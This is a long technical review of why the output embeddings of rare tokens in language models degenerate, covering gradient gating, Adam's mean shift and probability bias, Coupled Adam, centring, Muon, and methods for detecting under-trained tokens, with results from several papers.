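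The gradients on all the output embeddings sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent they cannot alone shift the embeddings' mean. The positive cosines across almost the entire vocabulary must therefore have a further cause.

### Freezing the rare tokens

Yu and colleagues tested whether rare tokens cause the embeddings of other tokens to degenerate. They divided the vocabulary into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. The first version of their paper used fixed thresholds instead, with rare words making up less than one in a million tokens of text. In its plots of a translation model during training, the rare embeddings left the main cloud first and the rest followed.

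They then froze the rare embeddings at their starting values and released them at a chosen step. In a run where they released them at step 8,000, the average dot products in the frequent and medium groups rose steeply only after the rare tokens began training. This timing is good evidence that the rare tokens trigger the change, since the frequent and medium tokens had already been training for 8,000 steps.

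This influence could plausibly act through the features. The gradient on a context feature is Σ_v p_v w_v − w_t. If the rare embeddings share a component c, moving a feature away from c can lower all their probabilities at once. The features then also share a component, and they pull the embeddings of frequent tokens towards them. This effect should be largest early in training, when rare tokens still have a large share of the predicted probability.

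In another translation run, Yu and colleagues kept the rare embeddings frozen throughout training. BLEU rose from 27.3 to 28.0, and the average cosine between embeddings fell from 0.528 to 0.023. Part of that fall is automatic, because frozen random vectors are nearly perpendicular to all other embeddings. But this effect could explain the whole fall only if about 79% of the vocabulary were frozen, assuming the trained embeddings kept an average cosine of 0.528 among themselves. The higher BLEU score suggests that the standard updates to the rare embeddings did not improve translation overall in this run.

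### Scaling part of the push

Freezing also prevents rare tokens from learning anything from their own contexts. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for the harmful part of the gradient. Their method, adaptive gradient gating, leaves the pull on a rare token r alone and multiplies the two parts of the push by gates g₁ and g₂:

- (p_r − 1)h when r is the target
- g₁ p_r h when the target is not rare
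- g₂ p_r h when the target is another rare token

The gates lie between 0 and 1. The second equals the token's recent count divided by the average count in the rare group, capped at 1, so it weakens the push only for tokens whose counts are below that average. The tokens in the rare group change during training.

Gating leaves the model's current predictions unchanged because each logit is a mixture of two identical values, one of which passes a gradient to the embedding while the other counts as a constant. A separate, ungated copy of the loss trains the features.

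The main test used a GPT-2-style model with 358 million parameters, trained from scratch on WikiText-103 with the Adam optimiser. Isotropy here is the ratio described earlier, which is 1 when the embeddings are spread perfectly evenly in all directions.

| Training | Perplexity | Distinct tokens predicted | Isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.51 | 13,143 | 0.377 |
| Both gates | 15.51 | 13,737 | 0.813 |
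| g₂ only | 15.48 | 13,018 | 0.367 |
| g₁ only | 15.51 | 13,682 | 0.701 |
| Both gates, rare group fixed after one pass | 15.55 | 13,614 | 0.752 |

Without g₁, the result is almost the same as with standard training. The push from positions with non-rare targets must therefore cause most of the loss of isotropy, as the argument from the common push predicts. Isotropy also improved in groups whose gradients the method does not scale:

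| Token group | Isotropy, standard | Isotropy, gated |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.510 | 0.702 |
| Medium | 0.330 | 0.714 |
| Rare | 0.278 | 0.813 |

Perplexity fell sharply on rare tokens and stayed about the same on frequent ones. Because rare tokens make up so little of the text, overall perplexity did not change, so doubling isotropy had no measurable effect on average prediction.

Some of the gain on rare tokens may come from predicting them too often. Gating multiplies the push by a factor g below 1, so the push before gating must be 1/g times as large to balance a given pull. If the features did not adjust, the embedding would settle where the model overestimates the token's frequency. Yu and colleagues report that the gated model predicted more distinct rare tokens than the human-written test text contained. They regard this as greater diversity, but it is also consistent with some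 overestimation.

The embeddings themselves did become more meaningful. In the standard model, the nearest neighbours of the rare token "policymakers" were "Steam", "death", "Venezuel", "includ" and "reason". With gating, they were "politicians", "environmentalists", "activists", "planners" and "economists". The rank correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings also increased on four sets of word pairs, from 0.35 to 0.65 on one set but only from 0.32 to 0.36 on RW, the set built around rare words. Since a common shift distorts every cosine, a fairer comparison would have subtracted the mean from both models' embeddings first.

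In English–German translation, gating reached a BLEU score of 28.70 with the base Transformer and 29.81 with the big one, compared with 28.38 and 28.94 for the cosine regulariser. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference of 0.32 for the base model is not strong evidence that gating is better.

### Tokens that a model cannot produce

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, identified a more drastic possible harm. If a token's output embedding lies strictly inside the convex hull of the others, no context can make it the most probable token. Its embedding is a weighted average of other embeddings, so in a model without output biases, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. Demeter and colleagues expected infrequent words to be most at risk because their embeddings are often short.

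They looked for interior words in two kinds of recurrent language model trained on WikiText-2, with 50, 100 or 200 embedding dimensions. In the simpler kind with 100 dimensions, they classified 5,205 words as interior. The highest probability each word received anywhere in the training text averaged 0.018% over the 500 best-placed interior words, compared with 15.6% in a model that only counts three-word sequences. The gap disappeared in the other kind of model at 200 dimensions, where interior words averaged 40.0%, compared with 30.9% in the counting model.

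The number of interior words is much less certain than the theorem. An exact calculation was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate method with an adjustable threshold. They set the threshold at the lowest value that classified at least 1,000 words as interior, so every model was bound to have some. They had checked the method against exact results only in ten dimensions or fewer.

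Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced this method with an exact one that also handles biases. For each token, they searched for a feature vector that gives it the highest logit. The search starts at the token's own embedding. If another token has the highest logit there, the search reflects the vector across the boundary where the two tokens' logits are equal, and repeats. If this fails, a linear programme either finds a suitable vector or proves that none exists within a generous limit on the size of the features.

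None of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never be the top prediction. The search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 belonged to the same collection of 32 models with 512 feature dimensions. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or noise, and only two were word stems. Affected tokens tended to be infrequent, as Demeter and colleagues had expected, but translation models usually did not need them. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and again found no such tokens.

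The number of dimensions largely explains the disagreement. With 10,000 random output embeddings, Grivas and colleagues expect no impossible tokens above about 30 dimensions. However, their test only checks whether some feature vector would give a token the highest score, not whether any real context produces that vector. A rare embedding that has drifted far from the average feature could be at the edge of the hull and still score highest only for features pointing the opposite way from nearly all real ones. Grivas and colleagues leave open whether some tokens are hard to produce for this kind of reason.

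The Chinese company MiniMax investigated why its M2 models could answer questions about the singer Ma Jiaqi but often failed to write his name. "Jiaqi" is a single token in their 200,064-token vocabulary, and fewer than five fine-tuning examples contained it. The model produced the name normally before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely changed the token's input embedding, but its output embedding was among those that changed most. Weight decay shortens a vector without changing its direction, so the push probably caused most of the change in direction.

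After fine-tuning, 4.9% of all output embeddings had a cosine below 0.95 with their original direction. Among Japanese tokens, which were scarce in the fine-tuning data, 29.7% did. MiniMax then added about 500 artificial conversations in which the model had to repeat lists of tokens, so that every token was a target at least 20 times. With this addition, no cosine fell below 0.97, and the model could write the name. So making each token a target a small number of times can prevent the drift. MiniMax did not measure whether the embeddings drifted in a common direction.

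## What the Adam optimiser does to rare tokens

Plain gradient descent cannot move the mean of the output embeddings, yet in trained language models that mean often lies far from the origin. Much of the shift comes from Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Because the gradients for rare tokens are mostly tiny, Adam updates their embeddings in much larger steps than gradient descent would. This helps the model learn rare tokens faster, but it may also cause the model to assign them too little probability.

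### Why gradient descent leaves the mean in place

The gradients (p_v − y_v)h on the output embeddings sum to zero at every position, and so also over a batch. Gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate η, so the changes to the embeddings cancel and their mean, μ, stays where it started, though individual embeddings can move a long way. The mean also stays fixed with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running total of past gradients.

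The argument applies only to untied embeddings, because tied embeddings also receive input-side gradients, which need not sum to zero. Weight decay shrinks the mean along with the rest of the embeddings.

### How Adam shifts it

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then changes the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This formula omits a correction for the first few steps. Since v differs between tokens, each token in effect has its own learning rate, and updates that would have cancelled under a shared learning rate no longer do.

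If ten tokens have equal probabilities and a feature coordinate equals 1, the gradient in that coordinate is −0.9 for the target token and 0.1 for each of the other nine. Gradient descent with learning rate η raises the target by 0.9η and lowers each of the others by 0.1η, so the mean stays the same. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its absolute value, so the target rises by η, each of the others falls by η, and the mean falls by 0.8η.

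Kar gives an exact formula for this change. Let M_v be a token's momentum in one coordinate and d_v the factor by which the optimiser scales it. Then

change in the mean = −η · Cov(d, M)

with the covariance taken over the vocabulary. The proof takes one line: M averages to zero, so the average of d·M is the covariance. A token that has not appeared recently has momentum in the direction of the average context feature, left by many small pushes, and a large scaling factor because v is small. The covariance is then positive, and the mean embedding moves away from the average feature.

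Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, who had traced the shift to v in 2025, found that v was roughly proportional to token frequency in their models, with an average R² of 0.85 for a straight-line fit. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times larger for the same momentum. This may also be why freezing the rare embeddings had such a large effect in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

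Kar also found that gradient descent, with or without momentum, preserves the mean embedding, as do Shampoo and Muon, which treat a layer's gradient as a whole matrix. Muon preserves it because the columns of the momentum matrix each sum to zero, so the combinations of them that Muon computes also sum to zero. Adam, RMSProp (Adam without momentum), AMSGrad, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent (which uses only the sign of each gradient) do not preserve it. In a test with 512 classes and 300 steps, the preserving methods changed the mean by less than 10⁻¹⁵, while the others changed it by 0.36 to 1.4, although these amounts depend on the learning rates.

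### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed Coupled Adam, a small change that replaces each token's v in the embedding matrix with the average of v over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. All tokens then have the same effective learning rate, and the output-side updates sum to zero again. They trained GPT-2-style models with three random seeds each, and four pairs of larger models with one seed.

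| Model and training tokens | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled | Isotropy, Adam | Isotropy, Coupled | Relative length of mean, Adam | Relative length of mean, Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20 billion | 3.03 | 2.97 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 760M, 20 billion | 2.68 | 2.65 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3B, 26 billion | 2.433 | 2.448 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 2.6B, 52 billion | 2.257 | 2.273 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
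| 1.3B, 105 billion | 2.278 | 2.277 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6B, 210 billion | 2.131 | 2.129 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

(The relative length of the mean is ‖μ‖ divided by the average length of an embedding.)

Coupled Adam improved the embedding geometry in every run. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, it raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word pairs from 0.54 to 0.67. It also gave more frequent tokens longer embeddings, the reverse of standard Adam. This agrees with the free-features theory, in which frequent classes have longer classifiers.

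The effect on loss is less clear. With Coupled Adam, the larger models did slightly worse on the shorter runs and about equally well on the longer ones. The differences on the longer runs were only 0.001 or 0.002 and came from a single seed, so they are weak evidence. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the weaker results to larger batches, which meant fewer steps for the same amount of text. Slower learning of rare tokens would fit that explanation, but they do not report loss by token frequency.

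Some shift remained even with Coupled Adam, and it grew with model size and training length. The paper suggests weight tying as a possible cause but does not test this.

They also tried gradient descent with momentum on the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model, with a learning rate 300 to 400 times the usual one. The embeddings' isotropy was 0.98 or higher. After 20 billion tokens, the loss was 3.00, between the losses of Coupled Adam and standard Adam.

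### Centring the output embeddings

A more direct way to remove the shift is to subtract the mean output embedding from every output embedding after each step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) calls this μ-centering. It makes the mean logit zero at every position but, like any shift shared by the whole vocabulary, leaves the probabilities and gradients unchanged. So Adam's common shift would be harmless in exact arithmetic for an untied output layer without weight decay.

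However, computers round logits, and between 128 and 256 the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first token's probability should be 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 reduces the probability to 0.091. Such errors can make training diverge. They are much smaller for logits near zero, where the representable values are closer together.

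Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and averaged how far the loss at each rate exceeded the best loss. For the largest untied model, this average was 0.41 with no remedy, 0.11 with z-loss (a common penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator), 0.07 with soft-capping (which squeezes the logits into a fixed range) and 0.06 with centring. They rank centring and soft-capping as equal because divergence depends partly on chance.

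Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested the rounding explanation in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* by changing the precision of the output layer. In 28-million-parameter models, the logits grew under Adam at every precision. Training failed earliest with pure bfloat16, later with mixed precision, and not at all with 32-bit numbers. In a 404-million-parameter model, they used gradient descent with momentum for only the output layer. Over 96 billion tokens, this prevented the failures and gave a competitive loss. Very low precision can also break the zero-sum property, because rounding can set the correct class's gradient to zero while the others remain positive. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) shows this effect in 32-bit training.

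### A lower probability for rare tokens

Centring does not remove another effect of Adam. Kar argues that Adam's scaling also biases the probability of each rare token, and that this bias would remain however long training continued.

His main result concerns a model that ignores context and has only one parameter per token, an output bias, so the best predicted probability for a token is its frequency q. Suppose the token appears once every N steps in batches of B tokens, so that q = 1/(NB). If the model predicts the token with probability p, the gradient on its logit is p at each step without the token and p − 1/B at the step with it. Under gradient descent, these gradients sum to zero over the N steps when p = q.

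RMSProp weights them differently. An occurrence produces a large gradient, so v jumps to some value v₀ and then shrinks by a factor of β₂ at every step until the next occurrence. RMSProp therefore divides the pull by √v₀, when v is at its highest, but divides the push n steps later by the smaller number √(v₀β₂ⁿ). The size of the effect depends on

κ = N(1 − β₂) = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

which is the mean gap between occurrences, in steps, multiplied by 1 − β₂. Since v has a memory of about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, κ is the gap measured in units of that memory.

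For long gaps, β₂ⁿ is about e^(−κn/N), and the pushes over one gap add up to approximately

(Np/√v₀) · 2(e^(κ/2) − 1)/κ

At equilibrium this equals the pull, 1/(B√v₀). Both v₀ and the learning rate cancel, which leaves

p/q = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

The ratio falls from 0.98 at κ = 0.1 to 0.77 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 5 and 0.03 at κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it scales the pull and the push equally. Kar proves that p is below q for any token that appears at regular intervals of three steps or more.

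With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ is 1 for a token that occurs once per 82,000 tokens of text and 10 for a token that occurs once per 820,000. In the earlier example of a 50,000-token vocabulary under Zipf's law, κ exceeds 1 for every token beyond rank 7,200. These tokens make up 86% of the vocabulary and 17% of the text. The rarest token has a κ of about 7, so its predicted probability would be 11% of its frequency.

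Pretraining batches are usually much larger. At 131,072 tokens, the batch size in the centring experiments, the rarest token's κ drops to 0.22 and the ratio rises to 0.95. Kar expects a large effect on much of the vocabulary only when batches are small, as in some fine-tuning.

### Tests of the bias

Simulations of a single token with regular gaps matched the theory closely, and adding Adam's usual momentum changed little. Random gaps made the bias much larger than the formula predicts when κ was high. For κ of 2 or more, the average logit was 5.9 lower than predicted, which corresponds to a probability about 360 times smaller.

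The exponential in the formula may explain why the trouble starts around there. The total push over a gap of L steps grows roughly like e^(κL/(2N)), so a few very long gaps contribute more than many short ones. If v kept shrinking forever, the average push over random gaps would be infinite for κ ≥ 2. In practice, v levels off at p², and no single push can exceed η.

Kar then simulated 5,000 tokens with Zipf-like frequencies, starting from the correct probabilities. At κ near 5, RMSProp with β₂ = 0.99 drove tokens' probabilities down to about 3% of their frequencies, compared with a predicted 22%. Below κ = 1, the bias was small, and slightly positive for some tokens. For tokens with κ of at least 1, gradient descent, AMSGrad and Coupled Adam stayed within about 5% of the correct probabilities on average. AMSGrad avoids the bias by using the highest v so far, which cannot shrink between a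 token's occurrences.

In the last experiment, Kar trained a small neural network on artificial text in which each of 2,048 tokens depends only on the one before. The true probabilities are known, so Kar could measure the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from them. Rare tokens here are those expected fewer than 0.05 times per batch of 256.

| Optimiser | Predicted probability of rare tokens relative to frequency | KL divergence | Mean logit |
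|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.80 | 0.094 | 0.0 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.228 | −46.8 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.159 | −8.5 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.124 | −5.3 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.124 | 0.0 |

(The ratios are geometric means, converted from Kar's average logarithms.)

For Adam with β₂ = 0.95, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.20, so the bias was again larger than expected. Gradient descent has no such bias in theory. Its ratio of 0.80 reflects unfinished training, so differences of that size are uninformative. AMSGrad's mean logit drifted even though its rare tokens were nearly unbiased, which confirms that the common shift and the probability bias are separate effects.

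The link between the bias and the worse fit is weaker. Adam with β₂ = 0.999 had almost no bias but a higher divergence than AMSGrad or Coupled Adam, so something else must contribute to the worse fit. The models also trained for about ten passes over the same 520,000 pairs, so they may have overfit.

Kar's preprint is dated 30 September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. All its experiments ran on an ordinary processor in under two hours. It is still unknown whether the bias is measurable in a large language model.

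### Adam learns rare tokens faster

Adam's scaling also greatly helps rare tokens. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on WikiText-103 and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam reduced the training loss in every group, while gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens.

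To test whether imbalance was the cause, they introduced it into MNIST, an image dataset with ten classes of handwritten digits and about 5,000 images per class. They added roughly 10,000 classes of five images each, distinguished by a small barcode in the corner. On the original digits, both gradient descent and Adam drove the loss to zero. On the extended set, gradient descent hardly learned the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. The difference appeared even when every step used the full dataset, so noise from small batches cannot explain it.

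Gradient descent uses one learning rate for all classes, and a rate that suits rare classes would make training unstable on frequent ones. In a simplified problem where each class has its own input, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on a class with frequency q falls like 1/(qt), where t is training time, so a class 10,000 times rarer takes 10,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, which they analyse in place of Adam, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

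*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) extends the comparison to whole vocabularies, using a linear model that predicts each token from the previous one. Under Zipf's law with exponent 1, the number of steps needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size for gradient descent, but only with its square root for sign descent. The predictions matched runs on real text with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens. Sign descent scales worse than gradient descent when token frequencies fall faster with rank than this law predicts, as they may in the tail of real text.

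### Fast learning with a biased end point

These findings are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Kunstner and colleagues measured how quickly the loss falls from a poor start, whereas Kar calculated where a token's probability settles. Their theories also assume different gradients. The proof by Kunstner and colleagues uses the full dataset at each step, so every token contributes to every gradient and sign descent moves each token's logit in the right direction. The bias arises only when most batches don't contain the token.

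With small batches, dividing each gradient by its recent root-mean-square size has two effects on a very rare token. When the token appears, RMSProp with β₂ = 0.95 raises its logit by about 4.5η in the simplified model, however rare the token is, whereas gradient descent would raise it by about η/B. The model can therefore learn quickly from a few examples. But late in a long gap between appearances, the downward push on the logit has also grown towards η per step, however small the token's probability already is.

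A biased prediction can still be far better than an unlearned one. Suppose a token makes up one in 570,000 of the tokens in a text. If a model has learned nothing about the token's contexts and gives it that probability everywhere, the loss at each occurrence is 13.3 nats. If another model has learned to give the token a probability of 0.1 in the right contexts, but a bias cuts this to 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats.

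Gradient descent fitted Kar's small network best, but this does not contradict Adam's advantage either. The network's data contain only 2,048 distinct tokens, and Kunstner and Bach's theory predicts that gradient descent falls further behind as the vocabulary grows. Chen and colleagues' good results are harder to reconcile with slow learning of rare tokens, because they used a real vocabulary. However, they also used a separately tuned learning rate, heavy momentum and very long training, and they report only the overall loss.

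Raising β₂ reduces the bias but can slow optimisation. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) analyses a simple problem with rare large gradients and finds that progress can slow in proportion to the square root of the memory length, 1/(1 − β₂). Going from 0.95 to 0.999 lengthens the memory from 20 steps to 1,000, so progress would be about seven times slower.

### Muon and rare facts

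Kar lists Muon among the methods that preserve the mean. Muon also helps with rare items, though in other layers. It sets all the singular values of an update to about 1, so patterns from rare examples count as much as those from common ones.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the frequently appearing people well with every optimiser tested. On the rare ones, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did better than Adam.

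Muon is normally used with Adam still training the embeddings and the output layer, so this gain must come from the layers in between. Wang and colleagues located it by switching one group of layers at a time from Adam to Muon, training on ordinary web text. The validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon on all attention and feed-forward weights. Using Muon only for the feed-forward weights and the attention weights that carry content gave 3.59, nearly the full benefit. Using it only for the weights that determine where attention goes gave 3.89.

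Their theory covers a single layer that stores facts, with fixed, perpendicular embeddings. With Muon, by the time the layer has learned one fact almost perfectly, it has learned all the others about equally well, whatever their frequencies. With gradient descent, the worst-learned fact can still have a probability near zero at that point. Adam, modelled as sign descent, can behave like either, depending on the embeddings. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) derives a related advantage over gradient descent when all classes count equally.

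Wang and colleagues do not show how Muon would treat rare output embeddings, because their theory keeps the output embeddings fixed and their experiments train them with Adam. Kar proves that Muon would keep the mean of these embeddings in place, but does not test whether it would give rare tokens the right probabilities.

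## Whether merging and drifting are the same thing

Studies of minority collapse and of representation degeneration often rely on the same measurement, a high cosine between the output embeddings of rare tokens. Three different changes to a pair of rare embeddings, w_a and w_b, can produce it:

- Merging: the difference w_a − w_b goes to zero.
- Common shift: every embedding in the vocabulary gains the same large component, and w_a − w_b stays as it was.
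- Closing angle: the rare embeddings gain a large component that the frequent ones lack, and w_a − w_b persists. This is what happens in the three-class example at very small weight decay.

Minority collapse is merging. The narrow cone of representation degeneration could come from any of the three, or from a mixture.

### Three arrangements with the same cosine

Take a vocabulary of two frequent and two rare tokens in two dimensions. The four embeddings start at the corners of a square.

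| | Frequent tokens | Rare tokens | Cosine of rare pair | Same, after subtracting the vocabulary mean | Distance between rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, ±1) | (1, ±1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Merging | (−1, ±1) | (1, ±0.1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Common shift | (8, ±1) | (10, ±1) | 0.98 | 0 | 2 |
| Closing angle | (−10, ±1) | (10, ±1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 |

Subtracting the vocabulary mean identifies the common shift, because it restores the original square. In the other two cases the mean is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, but the distances differ by a factor of ten. Subtracting the mean of the rare pair and then taking a cosine would not help, because any two different vectors point in opposite directions once their own mean is subtracted, and only their remaining length is informative.

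Distances depend on the scale of the embeddings, so it is safer to measure how much the log odds between the two tokens, (w_a − w_b) · h, vary between contexts. For a context feature h whose second coordinate is 1.5, the odds between the rare tokens are 20 to 1 under a common shift or a closing angle, but only 1.35 to 1 in the nearly merged case.

In real vocabularies, a shift common to all embeddings is hard to distinguish from a shrinking angle between rare-token embeddings, because most tokens are rare. Suppose rare tokens make up 90% of the vocabulary and their embeddings share a component c that the other embeddings lack. The vocabulary mean then contains 0.9c, so centring leaves the rare tokens with only 0.1c and lowers the cosines between them almost as much as if every token had shared c. However, the output probabilities stay unchanged only when the shift is shared by every token.

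### What each account predicts

| | Merging | Common shift | Closing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the vocabulary mean | Cosine stays near 1 | Cosine returns to its value without the shift | Cosine stays near 1 if the embeddings sum to zero |
| Weight decay | Causes it above a threshold | Shortens the mean | Angle closes in the limit of weak decay |
| Optimiser | Any that reaches the minimum | Adam and similar methods, but not gradient descent or Muon | Theory covers gradient descent; Adam is open |
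| Output probabilities | Equal for merged tokens in every context | Unchanged if the output layer is untied | Rare tokens remain distinguishable |

Weight decay distinguishes the accounts most clearly, because it causes merging but opposes a common shift. In Kar's small language model, a weight decay of 0.1 reduced the drift of the mean logit under Adam from −46.8 to −16.0. Decay shrinks all the embeddings by the same factor, so it does not change the cosines between them. Stollenwerk and colleagues therefore list it among the methods that do not suppress anisotropy.

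### Tokens that never occur

The accounts are hardest to separate for vocabulary tokens that never appear in the training text. Their output embeddings receive only the push, so they drift together. They may also merge, as the classifiers of image classes without training images did. While two such tokens have equal probabilities, only weight decay changes the difference between their embeddings, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step. With a constant learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay λ of 0.1, about 5% of the initial difference remains after 100,000 steps. The shared component remains because the push keeps adding to it. Without weight decay, most of the difference would remain too.

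The merging threshold √n/N also implies this, since it is zero for tokens with no examples, so any regularisation at all merges them. Merging them doesn't raise the training loss, because telling them apart wouldn't improve the prediction at any position in the training data. Unused tokens can therefore merge even when every other token in the model stays distinct, so their geometry is poor evidence about tokens that are merely rare.

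Kar's experiment shows that unused tokens move relative to the others, beyond any shift common to all tokens. Half of the 4,096 vocabulary entries in his language model never occurred. After training, their average log-probability was −13.5 with gradient descent, −13.2 with Coupled Adam, −27.4 with Adam and −20.5 with Adam plus weight decay. Under Adam, the geometric mean of their probabilities was about one in 800 billion. For sign descent, Kar proves that the logit of a token that never occurs falls by exactly the learning rate at every step.

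### Finding under-trained tokens from their embeddings

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this shared direction to find tokens that had hardly appeared in models' training data. Such tokens, like "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's vocabulary, can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

Land and Bartolo's method for tied embeddings starts from tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never appear in valid text. It averages their output embeddings and ranks every other token by its cosine distance from that average. For most untied models, they instead rank tokens by the length of the input embedding. An input embedding gets no gradient when its token is absent, so weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Unused input embeddings therefore merge as well, but at the origin and without a gradient moving them there.

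Land and Bartolo then tested the top 2% of candidates with three repetitive prompts in which a normal token would get a high probability. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 67 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 XL, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo v1.7 7B have nearly the same vocabulary, but they confirmed 14 tokens in Pythia and 178 in OLMo. They attribute such differences largely to how well the tokenizer's training data match the model's.

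In an appendix, Land and Bartolo tested the role of the common shift. Because the rows of Gemma's embedding matrix were very similar, they repeated the ranking after subtracting the vocabulary mean, and again after removing the strongest principal component. In Gemma 2B, the number of confirmed tokens was 3,161 originally, 3,310 after the first change and 2,889 after the second. It hardly changed in Gemma 7B (800, 802 and 797), and in GPT-2 Medium it was 49 each time. The direction that marks under-trained tokens therefore remains after centring, so it cannot be just a common shift. Ranking by ordinary distance from the average unused embedding worked about as well. That would also fit merging, but a ranking shows only which tokens are closest to the reference, not whether they coincide.

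OLMo's first version had no weight decay, so it can help distinguish drift from merging by regularisation. Its input embeddings were useless for finding under-trained tokens, and Land and Bartolo write that it requires the output-based measures instead. If those measures work, the shared direction does not depend on weight decay, which favours drift. However, Land and Bartolo report no counts for this version, and they call their explanation a working hypothesis. They suggest that, besides the common push, the model may learn a constant direction in its features that gives very low logits to tokens that are never correct. In the terms used here, that would be a component specific to unused tokens.

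The prompt results also limit how large a merged group can be, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. If k tokens have the same output embedding and the model has no output biases, they have equal probabilities in every context, so none of them can exceed 1/k. Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, almost its whole vocabulary. All but 191 reached a probability of at least 1% in some prompt, so none of those can belong to a merged group of more than 100. This rules out minority collapse across the rare part of OLMo's vocabulary, but not merging in smaller groups. The results for the other 191 are ambiguous, because a token whose logit has drifted very low stays below 1% whether or not it has merged with others.

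A failure to copy could also originate deeper in the network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the copying mechanism differs with token frequency in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each of four frequency bands, they extracted the parts of the network responsible for copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The extracted parts differed between bands, but those from one band also worked on tokens from the others, and internal representations could be swapped between bands. This weakly supports the view that the failure originates in the embeddings.

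### Weight decay and the loss on rare tokens

If regularisation merges rare tokens, stronger weight decay should damage them first. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) tested how weight decay affects tokens of different frequencies. They trained two OpenELM models, with 270 million and 3 billion parameters, and two Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The main dataset was 25,000 film reviews, tokenised with a vocabulary of 32,005. They trained for 10,000 steps per run with AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay, and used five random seeds for each setting.

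As decay increased from 0 to 2, the loss on tokens that occurred one to three times rose steeply, while the loss on tokens that occurred roughly 20,000 to 59,000 times barely changed. The ordinary training loss does not show this rise clearly because frequent tokens dominate it, so Pinto and colleagues also computed a balanced loss, in which each token in the vocabulary counts equally.

| Weight decay | Ordinary training loss | Balanced loss | Per-token accuracy |
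|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

At a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, the balanced loss rose by only 0.004 nats. At 1.0 it was about two and a half times its original value, so strong decay does hurt predictions of rare tokens more. But accuracy, which is the better test for merging, hardly fell. At most one token in a merged group can be the top prediction, so at least half of all merged tokens would have an accuracy of zero. If the accuracy in the table weights tokens equally, as the balanced loss does, at most 2.6% of tokens can have merged even at a decay of 1.0.

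Pinto and colleagues explain their results with the threshold of Dang and colleagues, below which the model stops learning a class. The same theory predicts extra harm to rare tokens long before that point. Inserting the margin M_k into the softmax gives the probability of the correct token as

p = 1 − √(n₀/n), with n₀ = N²λ_Z²(K−1)/K

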